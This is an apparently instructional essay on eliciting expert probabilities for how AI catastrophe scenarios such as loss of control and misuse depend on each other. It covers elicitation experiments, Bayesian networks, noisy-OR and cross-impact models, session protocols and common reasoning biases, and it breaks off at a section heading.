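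Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010) compared five ways of eliciting how two quantities vary together. The pairs were male and female life expectancy in the same country, the height and weight of male students, and the times to failure of vehicles. Werner and colleagues cite the experiment in one place as evidence for asking for the correlation directly, but in their fuller account the most accurate method was a conditional question. It told participants the exact value of one quantity and asked for low, middle and high estimates of the other, and it produced no inconsistent answers. The worst method asked participants how much their uncertainty about one quantity would shrink if they knew the other. Many of their answers implied a negative correlation or none, although every pair was positively correlated.

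Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2004) studied the case closest to yes-or-no events. Participants used a small simulation to learn how three invented causes made an unknown rock defy gravity, and then estimated the probability of the effect for different combinations of causes. They were least accurate when they gave the conditional probability directly for each combination. They were most accurate when asked for the probability of the effect with one named cause present, the other named causes absent, and unnamed causes still able to act. This is also a conditional probability, but for a simpler situation, and a formula then calculates the probabilities for the combinations. The result is stronger evidence against asking people to weigh several conditions at once than against conditional questions in general.

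### Fourteen experts on air pollution

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested a harder case with several linked quantities. Their 14 experts were nine graduate students with formal training in statistics and five researchers. They judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in five zones related to fine particles in the air at a monitoring site in Alabama. One data set followed real measurements. In the other, the experimenters had changed the strength of the correlations and made one negative.

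In one method, experts gave conditional probabilities as counts. They considered the samples in which emissions from one zone were above their median, and estimated how many of those samples also had particle pollution above its median. Later questions added more zones, until experts had to assume that emissions from all five were above their medians. In the other method, experts estimated the correlation between particle pollution and emissions from one zone, then the ratio of each other zone's correlation to that one. Seven experts used conditional probabilities on the real data and correlations on the altered data, and the other seven did the reverse.

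The researchers scored the answers by the average error in each correlation and by the distance between the expert's whole set of correlations and the true set. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible.

| Data | Method | Average error per correlation | Average distance for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Correlations and ratios | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Real | Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |
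| Altered | Correlations and ratios | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Altered | Conditional probabilities | 0.49 | 0.69 |

On the first score, correlations were clearly better on the real data and about equal on the altered data. On the second, conditional probabilities were slightly better on both, but the differences were not statistically significant. The scores can disagree because the distance depends on how the correlations fit together. It approaches 1 when an expert implies a perfect link that doesn't exist, so one extreme answer can give an otherwise good set a bad score.

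Results varied more between people than between methods. Among the seven experts who gave correlations for the real data, the distances ran from 0.13 to 0.91. This group had the three best results and the two worst. The seven who gave conditional probabilities for the same data all fell between 0.35 and 0.72. Different people used each method on each set of data, so a few unusually good or bad judges could have produced either result. The more useful finding for an analyst may be that, on the real data, errors in the conditional method tended to grow as the questions added conditions.

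Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, asked seven experts for the correlations between flood peaks on ten tributaries of the Meuse. The experts used software that blocked impossible values and translated each correlation into conditional probabilities as they worked. All seven gave correlations that closely resembled the measured ones. The study shows that experts can work with correlations and conditional probabilities side by side, but it cannot rank this method against others because every expert used the same one. Rongen and colleagues write that the research does not give a straightforward answer about which method suits which task.

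### Why practitioners prefer the method that did poorly

Analysts who elicit dependence for real decisions mostly ask for conditional probabilities. Werner and colleagues found 53 published case studies. Some used more than one form of question, and the reported percentages fit a total of 59 uses. About 61% of the uses were for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where arrows connect events and each event has probabilities given its direct causes. For these networks, analysts mainly elicited conditional probabilities and verbal ratings. Environmental and ecological studies made up 39% of the uses, infrastructure 24% and energy 12%.

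The same review gives reasons not to treat common practice as good practice. In 37% of uses, the published account did not explain how the analysts combined the experts' answers. About 22% of uses involved fewer than five experts, and only 15% involved the five to ten recommended by guides to eliciting single quantities. In a further third, the analysts reported only that there were several experts. Analysts also often used students in place of experts.

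The preference for conditional probabilities is partly a matter of convenience. A Bayesian network takes them as inputs, so the analyst can enter an expert's answer directly. Turning a correlation into a conditional probability requires an assumption about the shape of the whole joint distribution, which the expert may never have considered. Conditional probabilities are also easier to defend to a sceptical reader because they refer to events that somebody could observe.

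A better reason is that experts often know how a system works without having seen it vary. Clemen and Reilly accept this, though their own research helped make the case for asking for correlations directly. They think conditional probabilities may be much more straightforward when an expert reasons from causes and the events have only a few possible outcomes. In their example of a nuclear reactor, an expert would probably judge the chance that the containment vessel fails given which subsystems have already failed. They add that the expert could still choose to give correlations between the subsystems for convenience.

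The experiments also favored correlation in some ways that questions about AI risk would not. Most people have seen thousands of adults and have a fair sense of how weight varies with height, but nobody has seen a population of AI catastrophes. Werner and colleagues warn that researchers have often tested correlation questions only on simple examples like height and weight. The participants also usually had some statistical training, whereas an expert on AI security may not have used a correlation coefficient since university.

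Scoring can favour correlation too. When researchers measure accuracy by the error in a correlation, they must first convert conditional probabilities into correlations, which magnifies small mistakes. For two normally distributed quantities, if one has a 60% chance of being above its median when the other is above its own, their correlation is 0.31. If the chance is 70%, the correlation is 0.59. A mistake of ten percentage points in the conditional probability therefore becomes an error of 0.28 in the correlation, larger than the average error in Clemen and Reilly's pilot. If researchers converted correlations into conditional probabilities instead, the same mistakes would look smaller.

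None of this explains away the inconsistent answers, or participants' rating of conditional and joint probabilities as the hardest questions. Each form of question can also lead to its own mistakes. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) lists confusing P(B | A) with P(A | B) as a known error with conditional questions. Although the experiments are good evidence that untrained people handle conditional probabilities badly without help, they only weakly support the claim that the same people would do better with correlations between rare events that have never happened.

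### A choice for AI scenarios

Conditional probabilities are the better choice for AI scenarios, mainly because they can distinguish between causes. In both of the earlier cases, loss of control and misuse always occur together, but in one, loss of control causes the misuse, and in the other, the theft of a model causes both. An expert would give the same joint probability, two-by-two table, correlation, concordance and verbal rating in both cases. Only a conditional question, or a ratio between two conditional probabilities, can show what happens to misuse if somebody prevents loss of control. The shifting limits on correlations between rare events are another reason to avoid using correlations.

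The analyst still has to choose which conditional probability to ask for. Asking for the risk of misuse if loss of control does not happen often gives people the number they want, but rounding that number can distort the rest of the table. If both scenarios have a 10% probability, the answer has to lie between 0% and 11.1%, and lowering it from 6% to 5% raises the implied probability of misuse given loss of control from 46% to 55%.

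Asking what happens if loss of control does occur makes the rounding harmless. The remaining risk follows from the other answers:

P(B | not A) = (P(B) − P(A) × P(B | A)) / (1 − P(A))

If the expert says 60% when their real view is closer to 50%, the risk of misuse without loss of control changes only from 5.6% to 4.4%. But the expert has to picture a world in which AI systems have already killed more than a tenth of humanity, or are about to. Some experts will find that harder than picturing a world where this did not happen, so asking both questions and comparing the answers is worthwhile.

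The analyst can then show the expert the whole table, which seems to have helped Moskowitz and Sarin's participants:

> Your answers imply that, out of 1,000 possible futures, both catastrophes happen in 50, only loss of control in 50, only misuse in 50 and neither in 850. Misuse therefore happens in 50 of the 900 futures without loss of control, or 5.6%. Which of these numbers, if any, would you change?

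The other forms are useful in fewer situations. A ratio helps when an expert has a view about the link but resists giving a standalone probability. A verbal scale can help screen a long list, since ten scenarios make 45 pairs and most may not be worth a numerical question. The analyst should use the verbal answers only to decide which pairs to ask about, without converting them to numbers. An answer of "no relationship" should not rule out a pair on its own, since strong links in opposite directions can cancel out.

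All of these answers concern the observed condition. The imposed condition needs its own question, with the longer wording from the last section, because its answer cannot be calculated from the table.

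## Reducing the number of judgements with a model

The questions in the last section cover two scenarios at a time, but most lists of AI failures contain more than two. A list of n scenarios contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A full joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of scenarios happening and not happening, so it has 2^n entries. Because the entries add up to 100%, the expert has to judge 2^n − 1 of them.

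| Scenarios | Pairs | Numbers in a full joint distribution | Numbers in a model with one common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 21 |
| 24 | 276 | 16,777,215 | 49 |

The survey by Saeri and colleagues covered 24 risks, the number in the bottom row. An expert might get through 45 questions in a day, but nobody can give 1,023 considered answers. The analyst has to ask for fewer judgements and estimate the rest with a model.

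### What pairs leave open

Asking only about pairs looks like a natural compromise, but it doesn't settle what happens among three or more scenarios. Suppose ten scenarios have a 10% probability each, and the expert says that every pair is independent, so each pair has a joint probability of 1%. At least two very different pictures of 100 possible futures fit all of these answers:

- Exactly two catastrophes happen in 45 futures (one future for each pair), exactly one happens in ten futures (one for each scenario), and none happens in the other 45. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 55%.
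- All ten catastrophes happen in one future, exactly one happens in 90 futures (nine for each scenario), and none happens in the other nine. The chance of at least one is 91%.

If all ten scenarios were fully independent, the chance that at least one happens would be 65%. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the highest this chance can be when the events are only pairwise independent, which is 91% in this example. In the 91% case, the chance that all ten happen is 1%, compared with one in ten billion under full independence.

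Any model adds assumptions about how the scenarios depend on each other. The expert should see and agree to these assumptions, because they replace hundreds of questions the expert would otherwise have to answer.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, the assumptions are the arrows that the expert leaves out. Building one takes four steps:

1. The expert lists the events that matter, including causes such as a race between developers as well as the catastrophes themselves.
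2. For each event, the expert names its direct causes, and the analyst draws an arrow from each cause to the event. The arrows must never form a loop.
3. The expert gives each event's probability for every combination of its direct causes.
4. To find the probability of any full combination of events, software multiplies together the probability of each event given its direct causes.

If a race R makes both A and B more likely, and A can also trigger B, the last step is

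P(R and A and B) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(B | R and A)

An event with k direct causes needs 2^k probabilities. Ten events that each have at most two direct causes need at most 35 probabilities in total, instead of 1,023.

In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, first presented in 1987, Henrion (2013) describes building a network of about 30 variables with a plant pathologist who advised apple growers. They began with a decision, whether to treat a tree's roots with fungicide, and left out anything unlikely to affect it. Drawing the first set of arrows took about a day. The pathologist generally put each probability into words first, such as "a toss-up", and then chose a number.

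Some missing arrows turned out to be mistakes. The pathologist first drew two arrows from records of cold winter weather, one leading to cold stress in the orchard and the other to regional reports of such stress. With no arrow between those last two, the network implied that anyone who knew the weather records would learn nothing about the orchard from the reports. The pathologist disagreed. He had been thinking of another event, actual cold stress in the region, which could lead to both the reports and cold stress in the orchard. Adding it solved the problem. An analyst can look for such gaps in a model of AI failures by asking, "If you already knew whether there was a race, would learning that loss of control happened change your probability of misuse?" If the answer is yes, the model lacks a cause or an arrow.

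When Henrion tried the finished network on typical orchards, its estimate of the fungicide's value was well below the pathologist's. After going through the calculation, the pathologist accepted the lower estimate. This is encouraging, but only one expert was involved, and nobody checked the estimate against treated trees.

Jackson and colleagues consider these networks useful for AI risk because they can show how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and because analysts can update them as test results and incidents come in. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers. A related paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the approach with AI-assisted phishing.

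### The noisy-OR rule

The third step soon becomes too long, since an event with ten direct causes needs 1,024 probabilities. The noisy-OR rule, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, reduces this to ten, or 11 with an allowance for causes that nobody listed. The rule assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, and that whether one cause succeeds has no bearing on whether another does. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

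P(effect | causes 1 to k are present) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first cause would produce the effect if every other cause were absent. The leak, p₀, is the probability that unlisted causes produce the effect.

Suppose an expert thinks that the theft of a powerful model has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic misuse, that publishing the model's weights has a 20% chance, and that unlisted causes have a 5% chance. If both the theft and the publication happen, the risk of misuse is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 31.6%.

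The wording of the question matters because unlisted causes are always at work in the real world. An expert who doesn't set them aside will answer 14.5% for theft and 24% for publication, which already include the leak. Putting those answers into the formula above would count the leak three times and give 38%. Henrion's version of the rule corrects for this by dividing each (1 − pᵢ) by (1 − p₀), which gives 31.6% again. The two versions are equivalent if the analyst matches the formula to the question, but people may find one question easier. In the experiment with the gravity-defying rock, participants were most accurate when asked to suppose that unlisted causes were absent too.

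The orchard network gives some idea of how far the rule's results differ from an expert's direct answers. The pathologist put the chance of late-season growth at 10% with none of the listed causes, 60% after a warm autumn, 80% after late pruning and 90% after both. The rule gives 91% for both. For visible tissue damage, an extended version of the rule needed ten numbers instead of 54, and Henrion reports that the results were very similar to the pathologist's direct answers. These comparisons are with one expert's opinions, so they show that the rule can reproduce a judgement but don't test whether the judgement was right.

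The noisy-OR rule fails when causes have much more effect together than alone. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, whose method has been used for defence problems, argues that causes in such networks seldom act independently. Suppose a terrorist group has a 2% chance of making a pandemic weapon if it has only a stolen model, 2% if it has only a trained virologist, and 30% if it has both. The noisy-OR rule would give about 4% for both instead of 30%. The basic rule also cannot represent a cause that lowers the risk, such as a treaty. For an event with causes like these, the analyst should ask about the combinations directly.

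### One common cause

A simpler network has a single driver with an arrow to each scenario and no other arrows. The scenarios are dependent overall, but independent once somebody knows whether the driver is present. For a driver R,

P(A and B) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(B | R) + P(not R) × P(A | not R) × P(B | not R)

For n scenarios, the expert gives 2n + 1 numbers: the probability of the driver, and the probability of each scenario with and without it. The expert doesn't have to judge a link between any two scenarios. Werner and colleagues describe this as widening the boundary of the model. In their example, a manager who can't judge how the costs of a project's activities depend on each other adds outside conditions that affect several costs at once.

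Take loss of control (A), misuse (B) and a third catastrophe, a war that AI-run weapons start by mistake (C). Suppose there is a 40% chance of a hurried race between AI developers, and an expert gives these made-up probabilities:

| | With a race | Without a race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (A) | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Misuse (B) | 15% | 3% | 7.8% |
| Accidental war (C) | 10% | 2% | 5.2% |
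| At least one | 38.8% | 9.7% | 21.3% |
| Both A and B | 3% | 0.15% | 1.3% |

With a race, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 61.2%, so the chance of at least one is 38.8%. Without a race, the same calculation gives 9.7%. The last column averages the first two, weighting them 40% and 60%.

An analyst who had only the three overall probabilities and assumed independence would calculate a total risk of 22.2%, less than a percentage point too high. But they would put the chance of both A and B at 0.86%, and the true figure in this example is 50% higher. All three together are nearly three times as likely as independence implies. A government planning for several disasters at once would therefore need to take the race into account, though one that only wants the total could ignore it.

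The analyst can also use the model to compare actions. Preventing loss of control while the race goes on as before leaves a 12.4% chance of misuse or war. Preventing the race without solving any of the three problems leaves a 9.7% total chance of loss of control, misuse or war. Preventing the race therefore reduces the total risk slightly more than completely solving loss of control, the largest of the three problems, though a modest error in the inputs could reverse this result.

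This comparison assumes that the race causes the extra risk. If fast technical progress causes both the race and the catastrophes, the numbers in the table could be the same, but stopping the race would reduce the risk by less. The distinction between observed and imposed conditions therefore applies to the driver as well as to the scenarios. If the decision is about stopping the race, the analyst should ask for the "without a race" column in the imposed form.

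The example also assumes that no catastrophe rules out another. If the first to occur would prevent the others, the chance of both A and B is zero. The totals still hold if the expert's numbers are net risks, meaning the chance of each catastrophe if the other two could not happen. If the expert has already allowed for the catastrophes preventing one another, the total is the sum of the separate risks, 24%.

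### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis still asks about pairs of events, but uses a simulation to combine the answers. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that it began as *Future*, a card game he and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described an event and its probability. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, turned the card over to see how much the probabilities of other events went up or down. Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

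In the later form that Gordon describes, experts give each event a starting probability, then answer a question for every ordered pair: "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" For n events, this takes n² − n answers, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for 40. Gordon remarks that with 1,560, "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". A program then picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. It repeats this until it has decided every event, which completes one run. After many runs, an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

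Gordon and Hayward's 1968 method had two faults, which they partly recognised. First, their formula could raise a probability P to no more than 2P − P², so an event at 20% could never go above 36%, however strongly another event promoted it. Second, when an event failed to happen, the probabilities of the other events didn't change. In the last section's example, loss of control and misuse are both at 10%, and loss of control raises misuse to 50%. Misuse should therefore fall to 5.6% if loss of control doesn't happen. If it stays at 10%, its overall probability is 14%, which contradicts the 10% that the expert gave.

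Later versions fixed both faults by working with odds and adjusting them whether or not an event happens, but a problem with the order of events remained. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, the experts said that more government intervention would raise the chance of declining returns on research from 20% to 40%. When Gordon made intervention certain and ran the program again, that chance rose only to 29%. The other effects of intervention were also about half the size the experts had given. The random order of events would explain this, because in half of the runs the program determines the other event's outcome before intervention has had any effect.

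Adjusting the odds pair by pair can also count a common cause twice. In the race example, learning that loss of control and misuse both happened raises the probability of accidental war from 5.2% to 9.4%. Multiplying the two odds adjustments gives 12.1%, because each already accounts for a race being more likely. Gordon acknowledges that the method leaves out interactions among three or more events, and says that including them would greatly increase the number of questions.

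More recent methods drop the simulation. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had already described which sets of answers are admissible and given limits on joint probabilities that could replace the random runs. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, treat each answer as a constraint on the full joint distribution, then search for the lowest and highest total risk consistent with all the constraints. This approach gives a total between 21.2% and 21.9% for the three overall probabilities and three pairs in the race example. The range is narrow because there are only three scenarios and all of them are fairly rare. The chance of all three together is less certain and could be anywhere from zero to 0.6%.

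In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo ask experts how many times likelier one event becomes if another happens. The answer is the same in both directions, which halves the number of questions. For A and B in the race example it is 1.5. Experts' answers are rarely fully consistent, so Roponen and Salo compute a joint distribution that fits these answers as closely as possible. When several distributions fit equally well, the software tends to return one that spreads probability evenly. Readers may not realise that this affects a single figure for total risk, so it is safer to report the range that Salo and colleagues calculate.

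Cross-impact balance analysis, another branch of the method, does not use probabilities. Experts score from −3 to 3 how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders another, and an algorithm searches for combinations in which the outcomes support each other. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes using the method to find possible stable futures for interacting global systems. Salo and colleagues argue that the method is a poor basis for risk assessment. In one published example, only three of 324 combinations passed the consistency test, and an analyst who looked only at those three could miss most of the risk.

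None of the repairs turns a probability conditional on observing an event into one conditional on causing or preventing it. Gordon tests a policy by changing an event's probability and running the matrix again, which treats every link as a causal effect. A cross-impact program might therefore show that preventing loss of control reduces misuse, even if the two are linked only because an AI race makes both more likely. A Bayesian network is better for decisions about prevention, provided the expert has drawn its arrows from causes to effects.

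### What a simple model hides

Events can affect each other in loops, which Bayesian networks cannot contain. For example, an AI race may cause an accident, and the accident may lead governments to slow the race or to join it. An analyst can represent this by splitting the race into two events, such as one before 2035 and one after, with the accident in between. Each split adds questions, so it is worth making only for loops the expert thinks are strong.

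Wei Dai's argument about legible problems describes one such loop, in which solving loss of control might encourage developers to hurry. If preventing A raised the chance of a race from 40% to 60%, the remaining risk would be 16.1% instead of 12.4%. Preventing A would still be worthwhile, because it would increase the total risk only if it pushed the chance of a race above 88%.

A missing driver is harder to notice. Weak computer security could make loss of control and misuse more likely whether or not there is a race, and a model with only the race would then understate the chance that both happen. The analyst can ask the question from the orchard example about the few pairs that matter most to the decision, since asking it about every pair would bring back the 45 questions the model was supposed to avoid.

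A yes-or-no driver also hides differences of degree. "A hurried race" could mean two companies releasing models a month early or two governments abandoning all testing. Experts who imagine different races will give different numbers. Using three levels of hurry instead of two would raise the number of judgements for ten scenarios from 21 to 32.

### Testing the links

Before asking the experts for more judgements, the analyst can check which links would change the decision. A fair test changes a link and adjusts the other inputs so that each scenario keeps its overall probability. Otherwise, the result mixes the effect of the link with the effect of making the scenarios more or less likely. In the table below, A, B and C stay at 11%, 7.8% and 5.2% throughout. The last column keeps the race as estimated but adds an arrow so that misuse also occurs in half of all cases of loss of control.

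| | Race has no effect | Race as estimated | All the risk comes from the race | Race as estimated, and A often triggers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 22.2% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| Both A and B | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| At least one, if somebody prevents A | 12.6% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| At least one, if somebody prevents the race | 22.2% | 9.7% | 0% | 7.4% |

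For a funder deciding whether to work on loss of control, the strength of the race's effect hardly matters, because the remaining risk stays between 12.0% and 12.6%. Whether loss of control triggers misuse matters far more, so it is the link to ask experts about in detail. For a government deciding whether to slow the race, however, the race's effect is the most important number in the model.

Errors in the probability of a cause are easier to assess. Henrion shows that the resulting error in a later event's probability is the original error multiplied by the difference between that event's probability with the cause and without it. The total risk is 38.8% with a race and 9.7% without one, a difference of 29.1 points, so an expert who is wrong by ten points about the chance of a race is wrong by only 2.9 points about the total. Because the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed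 one, the error never grows as it passes from cause to effect, and in a long chain it usually shrinks.

Reasoning from effects back to causes can magnify errors. In the orchard network, the weather made cold stress in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist thought there was only a 2.5% chance of hearing no reports if the stress was real, so the lack of reports cut the probability of stress to 33%. If he had said 10%, it would have been 67%. The same could happen with a model of AI risk if an analyst expects loss of control and then updates on a year without serious incidents. The conclusion would depend heavily on how likely such a year would be if the danger were real, and a small error in that judgement could reverse it.

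## Running the session and guarding against known errors

Once the analyst has chosen a model, experts have to supply its numbers. Psychologists have found that people tend to make the same few mistakes when they judge how events are linked, and a well-run session can prevent some of them.

Formal procedures for such sessions developed partly in reactor safety. Werner and colleagues report that a 1975 study, one of the first full studies of US reactor risks, used expert judgement only semi-formally, and that later studies adopted a protocol outsiders could trace. No single sequence suits every problem, but practitioners agree on the main steps. The procedure below adapts these steps to AI scenarios.

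### Before the session

The analyst starts by choosing experts from several specialities. A panel on loss of control and misuse needs people who know how AI models behave, how thieves break into companies, how hard it is to make a biological weapon, and how firms and governments respond to danger. Few people know more than one of these subjects well, and the links between scenarios often involve more than one. The experts don't need to be good at probability, since the training covers it.

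A mixed panel also helps because people's surroundings affect what they see as the cause of an event. In an example from the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth, a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks. Most people blame the hammer, but if this happens during testing at a watch factory, they more often blame a defect in the glass. Likewise, a security specialist and an alignment researcher could blame different things in the same story about a stolen model.

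Before the session, every expert should receive the same briefing document. It should contain the purpose of the exercise, the scenario definitions, the questions, the assumptions about future safeguards, and a summary of evidence such as test results and past incidents. The analyst then tries out the whole session on one or two people who are not on the panel. The analyst asks them to explain each question in their own words, to check whether they understand "given that" as intended, and times them to see whether there are too many questions.

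### Training and standalone probabilities

The main purpose of training is to explain what the questions mean. People interpret conditional questions differently. Some judge how strongly one event would cause the other, some how well it would predict the other, and some only how alike the two are. Werner and colleagues point out that textbooks make this worse by explaining independence as one variable having "no effect" on another, which sounds like a causal claim.

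A practice question with a known answer helps. Suppose that out of 1,000 houses, 100 flood, 200 lose power, and 60 do both. The probability of losing power given a flood is 60%, the probability of a flood given a power cut is 30%, and the probability of both is 6%. An expert who mixes up these probabilities can find out before the real questions begin.

There is little evidence on how well such training works. Simulations have helped students understand correlation and conditional probability, but Werner and colleagues caution that lessons from teaching students may not carry over to experts. Weather forecasters have become accurate judges of correlation through frequent feedback, but nobody can give experts that kind of feedback on AI catastrophes.

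After the training, experts give a standalone probability for every scenario. Without these figures, the analyst can't tell whether an answer of 20% for misuse given loss of control means independence or a strong link, because that depends on the standalone probability of misuse the expert has in mind. Werner and colleagues add that some experts may consider the process flawed without this step and refuse to judge dependence. Doing everything in one day is tiring, and a second day is hard to arrange, so the analyst could collect the standalone probabilities remotely a week earlier.

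### Reasons before numbers

Next, each expert explains how the scenarios might be connected. People's knowledge of a link is often fragmented, and they may overlook some of it if they have to give a number straight away. A rough sketch with arrows from causes to effects, as in a Bayesian network, is enough. The facilitator, who runs the session, can then go through the kinds of link described earlier and ask whether any are missing.

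*Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (Werner, 2018) develops a more systematic version in which experts map scenarios with and without the condition before giving numbers. For misuse, an expert might list thieves using a stolen model, terrorists using a model whose weights a company has published, and a government using its own system to crush its opponents. The expert then supposes that loss of control has happened and goes through the list again. Misuse of a stolen model may now look more likely, and misuse of a published model about as likely as before. Misuse by the government may look less likely, since the government may no longer control its system. The expert now has reasons both to raise and to lower the probability of misuse.

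Experts should make their first sketches alone, because one confident person can impose a structure on the whole group.

### Private answers, discussion and a written record

The experts then answer the numerical questions privately. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, Bedford and Quigley, 2018), which describes a method tried out on terrorism insurance, recommends using only one condition at a time and showing experts the range of answers that fits what they have already said. For example, if an expert has put loss of control at 20% and misuse at 10%, the probability of misuse given loss of control cannot exceed 50%, because even if misuse happened only in futures with loss of control, it would happen in only half of them. The facilitator should give experts both the limit and the reason for it.

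Werner, Bedford and Quigley prefer to show experts a range on the screen rather than correct their answers afterwards, which can make them lose confidence in the method. But the range might pull answers towards its middle, so it is safer to have experts write down a rough answer before they see the range.

The facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and leads a discussion. Some disagreements will be about definitions, and rereading the definitions settles those. For example, one expert may put the probability of misuse given loss of control at 60% and another at 15% only because they disagree about how to classify a case where thieves steal a model and then lose control of it. If they disagree about how often thieves would lose control of a model, the discussion may not settle it, and both views belong in the results. Afterwards the experts revise their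 answers privately, and they don't have to agree.

The written record should include the wording of every question, the briefing document, the sketches, each expert's answers before and after the discussion, the reasons for any changes, and the method of combining the answers. Keeping both rounds of answers lets readers check whether experts changed their minds because of an argument or just moved towards the most senior person's answer.

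### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

Several named methods organise these steps. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a task force report on healthcare decisions by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five of them, including the three described here.

In Delphi, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They may never meet, which limits the influence of rank and confidence. When experts are judging how scenarios depend on each other, the summary has to include reasons as well as numbers, because two experts can give the same conditional probability while believing that different links connect the scenarios. *BARD* (Nicholson, Azad and colleagues, 2020) adapts Delphi so that groups can build a Bayesian network together.

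Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps of IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Members of a diverse group study the problem independently, make private estimates and receive feedback on the combined results. After a facilitated discussion, each member makes a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* explains that groups can also do this remotely. To use IDEA for dependence, the analyst should add standalone probabilities and causal sketches before the first estimate, and show each expert the full two-by-two table that their answers imply.

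The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, usually ends with the group agreeing on a single probability distribution. According to O'Hagan's *SHELF*, version 4 of the framework added an "extension method" for dependence, in which experts judge one quantity conditional on another. For AI scenarios, a group could use this method to agree on the numbers for the common-cause model in the last section. SHELF users can also ask for the probability that two quantities fall on the same side of their medians, but that question is no use for rare catastrophes.

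An agreed estimate can hide disagreement about dependence. Suppose misuse has a standalone probability of 10%. Half the panel thinks loss of control would raise it to 20%, and the other half thinks loss of control would rule misuse out. If they compromise on a 10% probability of misuse given loss of control, their estimate implies that the two scenarios are independent, which nobody on the panel believes.

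Hanea, McBride and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers generally agree that structured groups can reduce biases, but disagree about how best to elicit and combine answers. The IDEA protocol seems the best starting point for AI scenarios because it includes discussion without requiring agreement.

### Confusing P(A | B) with P(B | A)

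The best-known evidence for this error comes from medicine. As the Association for Psychological Science recounts, David Eddy asked American physicians how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. He told them that 1% of women had the disease, that the test detected 80% of cancers, and that it gave a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. About 95 out of 100 physicians answered around 75%.

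The correct answer is just under 8%. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of those test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. Only eight of the 103 positive results are correct. If the physicians had simply ignored the 1% figure, they would have answered 89%. Their actual answer was closer to 80%, the probability of a positive test given cancer, which suggests that many mistook this for the probability of cancer given a positive test.

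Villejoubert and Mandel found further evidence in a 2002 experiment with 45 participants. They asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true given some evidence, and the probability that it was false given the same evidence. These should add up to 100%, but the reversed probabilities (of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and of the evidence if it is false) don't have to. When participants' answers didn't add up to 100%, the reversed probabilities predicted how the total would deviate.

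Suppose an expert gives the theft of a powerful model a 40% chance and catastrophic misuse a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of misuse catastrophes would involve a stolen model. The probability of misuse given theft is then 80% × 10% / 40%, or 20%. If the expert instead gives 80% as the probability of misuse given theft, they imply that misuse has at least a 32% chance (80% × 40%), which contradicts their 10% estimate. Confusing the two conditional probabilities does no harm when the events are equally likely, because the two are then equal. It matters most for questions that link a likely event to a rare catastrophe.

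Werner and colleagues recommend using counts instead of percentages, drawing diagrams, and discussing how the events are related. In tests, counts have helped people with problems like Eddy's. But those problems include all the numbers, whereas an AI expert has to supply them, so counts may help the expert less.

### Overrating links that make a good story

In a study reported in 1980, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother has them, or a mother is more likely to have blue eyes if her daughter has them. The two probabilities are the same if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Werner and colleagues report that 75 people gave this answer, while 69 thought the girl was more likely to have blue eyes and 21 thought the mother was. Among those who saw a difference, more than three times as many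 favoured reasoning from cause to effect as from effect to cause. Some may have misunderstood the question, so causal thinking might not explain the whole gap.

The same could happen with loss of control and misuse. An expert can easily picture criminals stealing a model and then losing control of it, and so might put the probability of loss of control given misuse at 50%. Loss of control leading to misuse is harder to picture, so the same expert might put the probability of misuse given loss of control at 20%. If both scenarios have a standalone probability of 10%, these two conditional probabilities must be equal. Asking in both directions reveals the inconsistency, and the expert can then decide which answer to change.

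Werner and colleagues also suggest asking experts for several alternative stories instead of one vivid one, and choosing experts with different backgrounds. Both are sensible, but the eye-colour experiment didn't test them.

### Rating a detailed scenario above one of its parts

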